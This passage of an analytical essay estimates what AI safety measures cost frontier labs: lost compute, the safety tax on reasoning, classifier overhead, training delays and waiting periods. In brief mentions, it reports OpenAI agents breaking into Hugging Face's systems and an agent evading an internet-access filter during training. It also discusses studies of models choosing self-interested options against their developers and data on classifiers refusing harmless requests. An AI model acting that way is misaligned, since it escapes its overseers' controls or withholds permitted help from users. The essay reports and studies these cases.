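Gan's formula also treats all research compute alike, but a lab can choose which part to cut. Capability grows because labs find better algorithms and train with more compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while training compute grows four- to fivefold, algorithms account for a little over 40 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a lab cuts compute for experiments by 10 percent but leaves its final training runs unchanged. With an elasticity of 1/2, algorithmic progress slows by 5 percent and overall progress by about 2 percent. If algorithms improve tenfold a year,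 as a newer estimate suggests, the overall slowdown would be 3 percent.

*ε* will probably rise as AI systems do more of the research, because their labour runs on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference grew 100-fold" in six months. A lab that moves research compute to safety now gives up some AI labour as well as some experiments. By the spending-share method, *ε* would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if human researchers went from half of a research budget to a fifth, with compute making up the rest.

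Some formal models of automated research don't include both roles of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI labour replacing human labour but leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It includes the caveat that a shortage of this compute could hold back progress.

Labs could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing what they achieve, though they concede this would be expensive. More cheaply, labs could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

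### One-off delay and slower growth

A lab that stops for six weeks and then resumes its earlier pace reaches each later milestone six weeks late, while a lab whose growth rate falls permanently drops further behind every year. The permanent drop causes a far larger loss over time, and people who object to safety spending often have it in mind even when the evidence is about a temporary pause.

In Gan's formula, a permanent cut in the research share behaves more like the first kind of loss than the second. A lab that halves its share has as much research compute as it would have had six months earlier at the old share, because its total compute doubles every six months. It therefore never falls more than six months behind, however long the path and whatever the value of *ε*. With *ε* at 1/2, compared with a lab that kept the old share, it reaches the month-6 milestone 2.0 months late, the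 month-12 milestone 3.3 months late, and the endpoint 4.1 months late. A permanent 5-point shift never causes a delay of more than 0.9 months.

This limit depends on compute growing at the same rate after the shift. If compute stopped growing, the lab with half its research share would stay 29 percent slower at every level of capability, and the delay would be longer for more distant milestones. A milestone that the original lab reached after 36 months would arrive 15 months late.

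Safety spending could slow the growth of a lab's compute through what Cunningham and colleagues call an economic feedback loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. A lab whose models arrive late may earn less and order fewer chips, which delays its later models further. Gan excludes this effect by taking the lab's total compute as given. That assumption is reasonable over 18 months, because labs order chips far ahead, but less so over five years. Cunningham and colleagues also note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment. A lab can therefore keep ordering chips through a delay if investors still believe in it.

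Research done by AI systems creates a shorter loop that does not have to wait for revenue. Better algorithms make a model more capable, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the added effort finds still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues define the strength of this loop as the product of three elasticities:

$$\text{loop strength} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$$

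*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *C* is AI capability. The first factor, the return to research, is how much a lab's algorithmic efficiency grows as its research effort grows, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The second is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. If the product of the three factors exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even when labs add no people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

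Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers into the formula, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Raising the index by one point takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Based on engineers' reports of their gains from AI, they estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which makes the loop strength about 0.6.

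At a loop strength of 0.6, each loss of algorithmic efficiency leads to a further loss 60 percent as large. A lasting cut in research inputs therefore eventually reduces efficiency by 2.5 times as much (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...) as it would without the loop. The loop also makes long-run progress 2.5 times as fast, so the eventual delay in months does not change. But the lab is further behind in efficiency on a given date, which matters most when a rival has not slowed down.

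When the strength is above 1, a lab's growth rate rises with its level of capability. After a six-week pause, the lab is less capable on each later date than it would have been and is improving more slowly, so the gap in capability keeps widening. Automated research could therefore make a one-off delay lower the lab's growth rate on every later date, even though the lab still reaches each level no more than six weeks late if its other inputs are unaffected.

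Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think that the loop has been getting stronger, so its strength could pass 1 soon. It could also weaken. AI may speed up only some parts of model training, and there may be a limit to how much those parts can improve. For example, a chip program that already runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed. The loop may also work mainly for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code. In that case the index would rise quickly without a similar rise in AI's economic benefits, and society would lose less from a delay than the index suggests.

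### METR's review of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the best outside evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including training compute and the test results of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

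The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This estimate, from METR, is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

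Gan's formula gives the length of a delay, so a lab has to multiply that by its current pace of progress to find how much capability it gives up. At twice the pace, Anthropic gives up as much capability in a one-month delay as it did before in a two-month delay.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very uncertain about that figure. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. In Gan's terms, productivity has risen rather than the growth rate of compute. This fits the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but it does not show that the loop has passed 1, because AI can speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. The acceleration does weaken their calibration, which assumes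 that algorithmic progress was steady. The two sources are also not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

Any estimate of *ε* from these figures depends heavily on how much AI has raised employees' productivity. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and the pace of progress doubled, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour would be about 0.28, and compute's would be about 0.72, assuming the two add up to 1. If productivity had only doubled, labour's elasticity would be 1 and compute's would be 0. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

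Records of output don't settle the value of *ε*. In a note that he presents as his own opinion, and that others at METR disagree with, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He does not infer eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. This lower bound is compatible with almost any value of *ε*.

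METR also looked for bottlenecks, which is the part of its work that bears most directly on *ε*. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the first part of the review, lists compute for experiments among the limits METR considered, so the finding is some evidence against the view that labs are already desperately short of it. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. A lab can also keep making progress even if every lost chip slows it somewhat, so the absence of a bottleneck does not mean that *ε* is low.

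METR says its estimate of the pace could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could make the acceleration larger than METR estimates.

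Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

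## What safety measures cost in the model itself, and when they pay back

Safety measures use compute that could have gone to capability research, and they also have drawbacks in the finished model. Safety training can lower the model's scores on other tasks. Programs that screen requests add computation to every answer and block some harmless questions. But some safety work also makes a model more useful, and an estimate of the opportunity cost has to subtract that benefit.

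### Training a model to refuse

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it to refuse harmful requests also changes how it does mathematics or translation, and can make it worse at them. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a training method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It uses "safety tax" only for the drop in a model's reasoning score caused by safety training.

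The problem is older than reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and others with first studying it in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lin and others showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. This method trains a model toward answers that people rate highly.

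In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance reasoning models lose through safety training. They started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They then trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests, using two versions of the training data. In DirectRefusal, a short, fixed line of thought came before each refusal, while SafeChain used long chains of reasoning. They tested reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME24 and MATH500) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). To test safety, they had another model judge the trained model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

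| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it erased all the accuracy the model had gained from reasoning training and left it below the model it was built from. SafeChain roughly halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points, or about a quarter of a point for each point of harm removed. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about half a point for each point of harm removed. Two methods are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the last reductions in harm lower accuracy the most.

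The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of its cost was lost ability in the model. A lab that looked only at its compute accounts would miss this loss.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. AIME24 has only 30 problems, of which the original model solved twelve and the SafeChain model nine. That three-problem difference accounts for almost half of SafeChain's average loss. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more 32-billion-parameter models, using only the science questions. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by a single point and reduced its harmful answers from 51 to 42 percent. The other model lost 8 points and became no safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

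Jiang and others, who created SafeChain, reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The order of training may matter. Huang and colleagues put safety training last and used only safety examples, which they call a simplified version of what developers do. In a passage they quote from DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, the company describes a last stage meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. A lab that trains for safety and reasoning together and checks scores along the way will probably lose less reasoning ability. The DirectRefusal result is better read as the loss from crude safety training than as the loss at frontier labs.

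It is also debatable which stage of training the loss should be attributed to. Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17 to 60 percent, so much of the later safety training repaired that damage. After both stages, the model trained with SafeChain was still 15 points better at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct. A lab could fairly describe the result as a smaller gain from reasoning training rather than a loss from safety training.

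### Cheaper ways to train

Several methods are meant to reduce the loss. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model loses less when the safety examples resemble text it would write itself. They base this on the model that lost only one point, which had the same origin as the SafeChain data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists RealSafe-R1, which draws its examples from an existing reasoning model and filters them for quality, and RPSA, which during safety training freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for verifiable results.

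Alignment pretraining starts much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better if it is trained on text about AI systems that behave well. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). For some models, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses the right action. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes.

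The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the added documents. The rates were 40 and 6 percent on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. A gap remained after both models went through the same later training, including ordinary safety training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

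Tice and colleagues found that the average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when they added the documents throughout training, and to 47 percent when they added them only near the end. Late insertion kept most of the benefit. After all training, models that got the documents in a short final phase chose the bad option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models that got them throughout. Adding the documents late also lets a lab treat an existing model without retraining it from the start.

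Some scores fell by more than the averages. When the documents were included throughout training, scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55 percent. When they were inserted only late in training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53 to 47 percent. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with different random starting points, so some of these differences may be chance. The models are also far less capable than frontier models, and choosing between two written options is an easy test of behaviour.

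The method takes little extra compute. Each training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, so 1 percent more text adds about 200, plus the compute other models use to write some 15 million documents. If large models also lost 2 points of ability, that would matter far more to a frontier lab than 1 percent of a training run, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Screening every request

Labs also put classifiers around a finished model to catch what training misses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system in which separate classifiers read each request and each answer. They added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. Refusals of users' requests also rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype used so much more compute and refused so many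 more requests that Anthropic thought it might not be practical to use.

The successor adds far less overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports overhead of about 1 percent and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on harmless requests. These figures come from different models and samples of traffic than the 2025 ones. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives a closer comparison. Its lead author is not the Cunningham who works at METR.

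| Design | Cost of the safeguard (older design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for flagged cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier for flagged cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In this comparison too, the overhead falls sharply, to 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent. That is 0.8 percent, close to Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. Refusals fell by only about a third, whereas Anthropic announced a drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The designs guarded different models, so this comparison isn't perfect either.

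Most of the reduction in computation comes from not running a compute-intensive classifier on every request. The final design begins with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while generating its answer. In an example using an open model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passed only about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier.

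Anthropic achieved this saving mainly through staff time. The paper has 29 authors, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, about one person's working year. The lab does this work once per design, while the overhead grows with every customer it adds.

These percentages are easy to misread because their baselines differ. Anthropic's announcement says that the single-classifier design increased compute by 50 percent, but the paper shows that this was 50 percent of the safeguard's cost. Based on the 2025 figures, that would have raised the overhead from about 24 to 36 percent of the model's cost. The 1 percent figure applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model.

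An average refusal rate also doesn't measure how refusals are spread across users. These classifiers screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their mistakes probably fall mostly on people who work in nearby fields. If 1 percent of requests were about chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that 5 percent of those requests were refused. A chemist who is refused one time in twenty may stop using the model for work, and the lab's average would barely reflect it. But the 0.05 percent counts every request the system flagged, so if some were harmful, the rate of mistaken refusals is lower.

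### What the overhead means for a lab

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for inference and 50 for capability research. If classifiers screen all of the inference, the lab can either take the extra compute they need from research or serve fewer requests. The table uses Gan's formula for the delay, with his assumed elasticity of 1/2 and 18-month path.

| | 23.7% overhead | 1% overhead |
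|---|---|---|
| Extra compute needed to serve the same requests | 11.9 units | 0.5 units |
| Cut in research compute, if research supplies it | 24% | 1% |
| Resulting delay in capability | 1.5 months | less than 2 days |
| Drop in requests served, if research is left alone | 19% | 1% |

At the 2025 rate, a lab that serves many customers would give up about as much compute as OpenAI's reported shift toward safety, if that shift was 10 percent of OpenAI's total compute. At the 2026 rate, the lab would give up almost none. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 4 percent to run classifiers. The classifiers therefore add 21 percent to the compute used for serving, which fits the older kind of system.

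Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If that figure included no safeguards, running classifiers on all the traffic would have added about $560 million at the old rate and $24 million at the new one.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors that check the work of AI agents inside a lab. The compute they need is a percentage of what the agents use, so it will grow as agents do more of the research. A monitor that has to read everything an agent does also can't use much less compute than the agent unless it is a much smaller model or, like the probe, reuses work the agent's model has already done.

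### How safety work can make a model more useful

People pay for models that do what they ask, so training a model to follow instructions is both alignment work and product development. Making a model more reliable also serves both purposes. If a coding agent sometimes deletes files it was told to keep, somebody has to watch it, and an agent that needs less watching gets more done with the same underlying skill. Tests of raw ability can miss this gain because they measure correct answers, not supervision time.

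Safeguards can also make it possible to sell a model at all. In 2025, Anthropic gave this as a reason for its classifiers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to release more dangerous models only if safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it hoped classifiers would meet this condition for models that could help significantly with weapons of mass destruction. A lab in that position cannot sell the model without safeguards. Even if they added 23.7 percent to serving costs, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost would fall only from nearly $7 to about $5.50.

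The lab gets that return only because its own policy, the law or its customers keep it from releasing the model without safeguards. A lab that would release the model without them gets a smaller benefit from the same classifiers, such as fewer accidents and lawsuits. Similarly, the research that cut the overhead from 23.7 to about 1 percent frees more than 11 units of compute out of 100 in the example above, but only for a lab that was going to run classifiers anyway.

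### Safety tests that track ability

Most evidence on the link between safety and capability comes from comparing test scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

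| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing despite attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

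Ability tests correlate with one another at about 68 percent on average, so the first three tests in the table measure ability about as well as ability tests do. Ren and colleagues found the same for around half of the safety tests they examined. Such tests make it easy to present gains in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing."

Small choices in how a test is designed can decide its result. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One correlated with accuracy at 96 percent and the other at 20 percent, because the first also scores whether the model's answers are correct.

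*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 tests and 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently, so a label such as "bias" is a poor guide to what a test measures. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

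It is less clear whether more capable AI agents are safer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, models had to spot unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions. Their scores had a correlation with MMLU of 0.71 under one scoring method and 0.16 under another. The second correlation had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested, which shows how unreliable small samples can be. The researchers also found that models with more knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise mentions preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more.

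The high correlations come from comparing models that differ mainly in size and training, so they are more naturally explained by ability raising the safety score than by safety work improving ability. A lab can improve its TruthfulQA result by training a bigger model, without involving a safety team. To measure the effect of safety work on ability, researchers have to add it to one of two otherwise identical models and compare their abilities. Two experiments did roughly this. Tice and colleagues found a small loss in ability, and Huang and colleagues found a large one. Neither experiment measured whether people found the model more useful, so both could have missed the kind of gains customers pay for.

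The negative correlations matter more for a lab's budget. Weapons knowledge grows with general knowledge, so a lab has more to suppress in each new model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 couldn't design a weapon. Work aimed directly at such problems seems to help. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, training agents specifically for safety reduced their vulnerability substantially more than one would expect from general improvements in ability. But a lab has to choose to do this work, because scaling up won't replace it.

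### Work that labs would do anyway

Some people argue that safety pays for itself, so that it has no real opportunity cost. This can be true of a lab's safety work as a whole and still be wrong about the next unit of it. Suppose a lab puts ten units of compute into work it calls safety:

| | Compute used | Value returned to the lab | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following and reliability | 6 | 9 | −3 |
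| Suppressing weapons knowledge, detecting deception | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A lab that cared only about profit would still do the first kind of work, because it gets back more than it puts in. A promise or a rule to do more safety work therefore changes only whether the lab also does the second kind, which costs it three units. Those three units are the opportunity cost of safety. Averaging the two kinds understates it, because the gain from the first offsets the loss from the second and brings the total cost to zero.

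Ren and colleagues' correlations with capability give a rough idea of which safety work pays for itself. Labs will keep making models more accurate and more pleasing to users for commercial reasons. Sycophancy and weapons knowledge increase as models improve, and a company may even lose customers by making its model less flattering. The correlations don't match commercial value exactly, because resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with capability but can be very profitable if a lab can't release its model without it.

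A lab might also neglect profitable safety work. It may not know which projects will turn out to be useful. If it publishes its methods, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, rivals get part of the benefit. And managers who need a stronger model this quarter may pass over work that would make the product more reliable next year. In those cases, outside pressure could lead a lab to do more safety work at little or no cost to itself. I know of no measurement that would show how much of this work remains undone.

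Anthropic's published safety share excludes mixed work, so it probably omits much of the safety work that pays for itself. The share is therefore a better guide to what safety costs the company than a broader count would be, although some of the work it does include, such as safeguards needed for a release, will also earn back its cost.

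## Delayed training runs and restricted access to models

Moving compute to safety research takes chips away from other work, but a lab keeps all its chips when it postpones a training run or withholds a finished model from most of its customers. It loses the difference in value between what those chips would have done and what they do in the meantime.

At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $2.6 billion on compute in six weeks. A training delay of that length would waste the full amount only if the company switched off every chip. It can use chips that aren't training the next model to run experiments, improve an existing model or serve customers.

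### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August it announced a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for good results on tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

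The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

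It is unclear when this pause ended. By early December OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. That suggests at least some of the work had resumed, although OpenAI could have done much of the training before the pause.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of the time or money it lost to either pause. One reader, RogerDearnaley, guessed in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that safety problems slowed the company this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay.

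Each day of the September pause probably held up more work than a day of the August one. Tool use lets a model run code or search the web, and a lab's coding agents depend on it. When OpenAI paused tool use for its best models, its researchers lost their strongest assistants as well as some training runs. They could presumably use older models instead, so the loss depended on how much worse those were.

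### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. The delay was still in effect as of early December.

Anthropic is using the delay partly to rebuild its infrastructure. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) describes highly restricted computing clusters for training and running the most sensitive models, which should make the weights harder to steal. The company is also replacing outside software with its own and revising its pretraining data, and it has moved staff to safety work.

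Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" before the essay, in its prospectus of 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even this hostile critic believes that the company rescheduled something.

Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up very little by waiting. The paragraph StanislavKrym reproduces explains why the company waited but not how it is using its chips in the meantime, so it doesn't settle the question.

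#### What the lab recovers

Suppose the delay is real and the run would have taken 90 days. Labs keep receiving new chips during a delay, so the run can start with more chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, Anthropic has 17 percent more compute after six weeks. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use, the same run needs about 12 percent less compute in January than in November.

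| What improves during the six weeks | Length of the run | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 days | 42 days |
| Compute, doubling every year | 83 days | 35 days |
| Compute, doubling every six months | 77 days | 29 days |
| Compute, doubling every six months, and algorithms | 68 days | 20 days |

The lab could instead keep the run at 90 days and train a stronger model. With both improvements, the January run would be equivalent to a run about a third larger than November's. Anthropic may not get the whole benefit, because it now checks whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. The new chips would also have to be in clusters secure enough for the run.

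Delaying a training run speeds up a lab's other experiments less than one might expect. If the postponed run would have used a fifth of research compute, the other research gets 25 percent more while the lab waits. With Gan's elasticity of 1/2, that speeds it up by 12 percent, a gain of about five days of research over the six weeks. Most of this gain is lost later, because the run uses that compute once it starts. The lasting benefit is that the lab learns some things before it commits to the run.

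A lab recovers more of the lost time over a longer path. If Gan's lab stopped all capability research for the first six weeks of its 18-month path while its chip stock kept growing, it would reach the endpoint only about half a month late. The same stop a year into the path would make it about a month late, because four times as many chips would be unused by then. Both figures assume that the delay doesn't reduce later chip orders.

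#### What the lab loses

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came to about $127 million a day. If the new model would have raised revenue by a hypothetical 10 percent, each day of delay would cost nearly $13 million, and a 29-day delay would cost about $370 million. A lab that already lacks the compute to meet demand can't serve many more customers when it launches a better model, so the extra revenue would have to come mainly from higher prices or from a model that uses less compute.

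Such a lab can also earn revenue by using the freed chips to serve customers. If the postponed run would have used 5 percent of Anthropic's compute, the delay would free about $130 million worth of compute over six weeks. At the company's average of nearly seven dollars of revenue per dollar of serving cost, that compute would bring in roughly $900 million. Additional customers probably pay less than the average, and chips meant for training may serve customers badly. Even at half that return, the lab could earn more during the delay than it loses by releasing the model late. But it would give up that income once pretraining started, and the model would still be late.

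Lost time matters more to Anthropic than either sum suggests. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs follow one another so closely. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead, and a 29-day delay about a third. A lead attracts customers and staff while it lasts, but the value of this is hard for outsiders to estimate.

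The new model would also have helped Anthropic's researchers with research. They will use the current one for longer, so some of their work will be delayed.

#### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. One could read the rise as proof that the delay cost the company nothing, and Tech Trenches writes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost".

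The share price can't support that conclusion. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them regardless of the essay. Tech Trenches mentions this and admits that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The forced buying could equally have hidden a fall. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay, and if the price already reflected it, the essay was unlikely to move the price again.

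The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was volatile. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that it had dropped below its $83 offering price the week before. The essay also contained other news, including a proposal for a law that investors might expect to help or hurt Anthropic. Even without these complications, the change in share price would measure only what shareholders expect to gain or lose, not what customers expect to gain or lose.

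### Waiting before a new model helps with research

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work during that time, once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. He wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

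All of the lab's chips and researchers keep working during the wait, but with the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, a wait of *w* days loses

$$\text{days lost} = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

because the lab does in *w* days what it could have done in *w*/*r* days with the new model. The formula applies to one model and assumes that the wait ends before the next one is ready.

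| Wait | New model speeds research by 10% | by 20% | by 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 5 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 15 days | 45 days |

If the doubling of Anthropic's research pace that METR estimated had come from four successive models in equal steps, each model would have sped up research by 19 percent. A 14-day wait would then set research back a little over two days per model, and the proposed law would set it back 10 to 14 days. A lab that releases several frontier models a year would lose this time with each one.

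Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of accelerating progress to add up the effect over a whole path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. Like the formula, their result depends on research continuing with an older model that is only slightly behind.

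Their totals imply that research accelerates steeply. By the formula, 14-day waits would add up to 37 days if about five successive models each doubled the pace of research, or if sixteen models each raised it by 20 percent. Someone who expects slower acceleration should therefore expect a shorter delay and less need for one.

The wait causes little loss and provides little protection because it is short. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's September essay, in which he hoped that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two". In their model, a 60-day wait adds about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous levels of ability. Fourteen days for each would total 84 days even if all research stopped during every wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting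 to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

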